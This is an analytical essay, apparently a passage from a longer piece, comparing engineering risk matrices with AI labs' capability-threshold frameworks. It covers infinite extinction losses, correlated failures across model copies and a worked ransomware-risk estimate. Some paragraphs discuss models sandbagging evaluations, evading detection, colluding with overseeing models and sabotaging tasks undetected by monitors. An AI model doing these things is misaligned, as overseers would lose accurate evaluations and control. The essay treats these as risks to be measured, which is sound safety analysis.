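If the chemical plant's grid had an extra column for infinite losses, every cell in that column would have to be red, because any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite. Cox's proof that the bottom row can't be red assumes a finite loss, so it would not apply.

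Likelihood would then make no difference to the rating. A model with a one-in-100 chance of causing extinction would get the same rating as one with a one-in-a-trillion chance, and a safeguard that reduced the first figure to the second wouldn't change it. Since nobody can prove that the chance is exactly zero, every frontier model might belong in that column, and the grid would then be useless for deciding between them.

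Assigning extinction a large finite loss would restore the order. At $10 million for each of eight billion lives, the loss is $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. The expected loss is then $80 billion if the chance of extinction is one in a million, and $80,000 if it is one in a trillion. The rating would depend on which probability is closer to the truth, and no test of a model can establish that.

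Feakins and colleagues suggest a principle from British safety regulation: reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company keeps adding safeguards until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

This is sensible for ordinary hazards, but if the loss is infinite, even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, so no cost is disproportionate. The principle works only if the company gives the loss a finite value or sets a separate limit on its probability, as with other irrecoverable losses. In the version that Ziosi and colleagues describe, some risks are intolerable however large the benefit. To decide when a risk of extinction becomes intolerable, developers would need the number they leave out.

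### Criticisms that carry over

Several of the faults engineers find in risk matrices also affect AI ratings, though threshold rules avoid some of them.

OpenAI's top severity category has no upper limit. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that kills 5,000 people therefore gets the same severity rating as one that kills five billion. OpenAI's document for regulators sets a much lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, but it also has no upper limit.

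A threshold rule doesn't calculate expected loss, so the missing upper limit matters less at first than it does in a matrix. It becomes a problem when the company decides how reliable the safeguards must be, because a one-in-1,000 chance of failure may be tolerable for the smaller attack but reckless for the larger one.

Likelihood is hard to rate without a history of failures. Some AI harms have one. The World Internet Conference cites an OECD monitor that recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards from media reports in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025. These counts depend on news coverage, so they don't measure how fast harm is growing, but fraud with faked voices is at least common enough to study statistically. Loss of control has no relevant historical data, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, so choosing a likelihood row for it would be little more than a guess.

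A threshold rule has an advantage here because a company can test whether a model helps novices with a dangerous laboratory procedure without knowing how many novices would want to attempt it. The test produces evidence before anyone is hurt, whereas it may not be possible to estimate the frequency of a disaster until one has happened.

But the test has to measure the capability correctly, and a model may be able to interfere by doing worse in the test than it would in real use, which AI researchers call sandbagging. In OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers, a Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection by a variety of testing methods. A good result could therefore mean that the model is below Tier 2 or that it is hiding its abilities. OpenAI proposes to find tests that overcome sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities. Assuming a limit is safer, but someone has to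 choose it.

### Models that change, and copies that fail together

An airliner's design stays largely the same after certification, whereas an AI model can gain abilities after its safety tests when someone connects it to new tools or finds a better way to instruct it. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single test as a lower bound on what a model can do. Ratings based on either matrices or thresholds can become out of date for the same reason.

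Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve companies scores of 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as more capable attackers. They also criticise clauses that let Anthropic and OpenAI consider what competitors have already released. If each of ten successive models makes an attack 20% more likely than the one before, each increase looks small, but together they make the attack about six times as likely.

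For biological threats, OpenAI compares the help a model gives against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, so that gradual increases still count.

A matrix that rates the failure of a single copy of a model can also miss the danger of many copies failing together. Suppose a company runs a million identical copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful failure in a year. If the copies fail independently, about one will fail per year on average. If they all share a flaw that the same event would trigger, all million will fail at once about once in a million years, with no failures in the other years. The average number of failures and the matrix entry for "one copy fails" are the same in both cases, but the second is far more dangerous if a million simultaneous failures can bring down something that one cannot.

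The copies can also influence each other. The World Internet Conference describes systems of interacting agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), which may divide work, adapt to each other or compete. If one agent passes a mistake to the others, an analyst can't treat their failures as independent.

A capability threshold doesn't solve this either if the company tests one copy at a time. The company would have to test groups of agents and check whether the system that monitors them shares their weaknesses. OpenAI lists collusion between a model and the models overseeing it as a research topic.

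### What a threshold rule loses without likelihood

Cox's main objections barely apply to a pure threshold rule. The rule doesn't rank risks by expected loss, so it can't misorder them in his sense, and a negative correlation between likelihood and severity doesn't matter. But it still gives the same rating to a model just over the threshold and one far beyond it, which is a form of range compression.

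However, the rule leaves out how many people use the model and what they want to do with it. Suppose two models are both rated High, but one has 1,000 vetted users and the other has 500 million users from the general public. If one person in ten million would try to use the model for an attack, the company should expect 50 attempts with the public model. The chance of any attempt with the vetted model is about one in 10,000, and probably lower because of the vetting.

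Likelihood also determines how good the safeguards need to be. If the 50 attempts on the public model are spread over a year and a filter stops 99% of them, the company should still expect one to get through every two years. A requirement for "robust" safeguards doesn't specify whether that is enough. Stelling and colleagues found no company with a measurable target, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules).

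An AI threshold leads to a list of safeguards but not to a required risk reduction, which older industries have ways to set. Feakins and colleagues compare AI capability levels with Safety Integrity Levels, in which a risk assessment sets a level and engineers then work out how much the safeguards must reduce the risk. The chemical industry uses a similar approach in its matrix, in which a 3 in a cell means the event must be made 1,000 times less likely.

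The forum critic gives a reason to worry less about this for biological and cyber misuse. People would probably misuse a model on a small scale first, and a company that runs the model on its own computers could then withdraw it. This argument is plausible for many cyberattacks but less reassuring for a new pathogen, where the first serious misuse could be the disaster. It also doesn't apply to models that anyone can download and keep.

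Without likelihoods, a company also can't add its risks together. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers generally decide whether to accept each risk separately and don't make clear how they would judge the combined risk. It is not even settled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

### A numerical estimate, step by step

Some researchers are trying to supply the missing likelihoods. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that Murray and others published in 2025, which has since been the basis for nine models of cybersecurity risk. One of their examples is a criminal group that uses AI to attack small firms with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. With invented figures, the method works like this:

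1. Analysts choose a representative scenario, in this case moderately skilled groups that send deceptive emails to small firms.
2. They break it into steps and give each a quantity to estimate: the number of attempts in a year, the share that get into a firm's network, the share of those that lock the files, and the average loss.
3. They estimate these quantities without AI. Suppose there are 2,000 attempts, 5% get in, 20% of those lock the files and each successful attack costs $500,000. That gives 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 20 successful attacks and a loss of $10 million a year.
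4. They estimate how much AI changes each quantity, using the model's scores on standard hacking tests as a guide. Suppose attempts rise to 6,000, the share that get in rises to 8%, and the share of those that lock the files rises to 25%.
5. They combine the results. There are now 6,000 × 0.08 × 0.25 = 120 successful attacks and a loss of $60 million, so AI adds $50 million a year.

In practice, the analysts would use ranges and carry the uncertainty through the calculation. If the number of attempts with AI could be from 3,000 to 12,000, the total loss would be between $30 million and $120 million, even with the other figures fixed.

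The calculation also helps a company choose safeguards. Bringing the number of attempts back to 2,000 would reduce the loss from $60 million to $20 million, while making the emails no more convincing than before would reduce it only to $37.5 million. The company couldn't tell from a High rating which safeguard would reduce the loss more.

Step 4 is the weakest part. A model may do well on a hacking test and still fail against a real company, or do badly and still save criminals a lot of time. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the estimates are meaningful only if the test measures a relevant part of the risk. They also note that researchers have not yet worked out when to rely on expert judgement for rare, severe AI risks.

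Ransomware is easier to estimate because it existed before these models, which gives analysts a baseline. For loss of control, the figure without AI in step 3 is zero by definition. Multiplying zero can't give a useful estimate, so analysts have to build the entire estimate from a chain of events that nobody has observed. Wisakanto and others have adapted methods from aerospace and nuclear safety that could help map such a chain, including techniques similar to fault and event trees.

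A company can still measure some links in the chain. For example, researchers could instruct a model to sabotage a task and count how often a monitor catches it. If the monitor caught all 300 attempts, the rule of three would support a miss rate below 1%. That figure would hold only for sabotage like the attempts in the test, because a model that chose its own moment and method might be much harder to catch.
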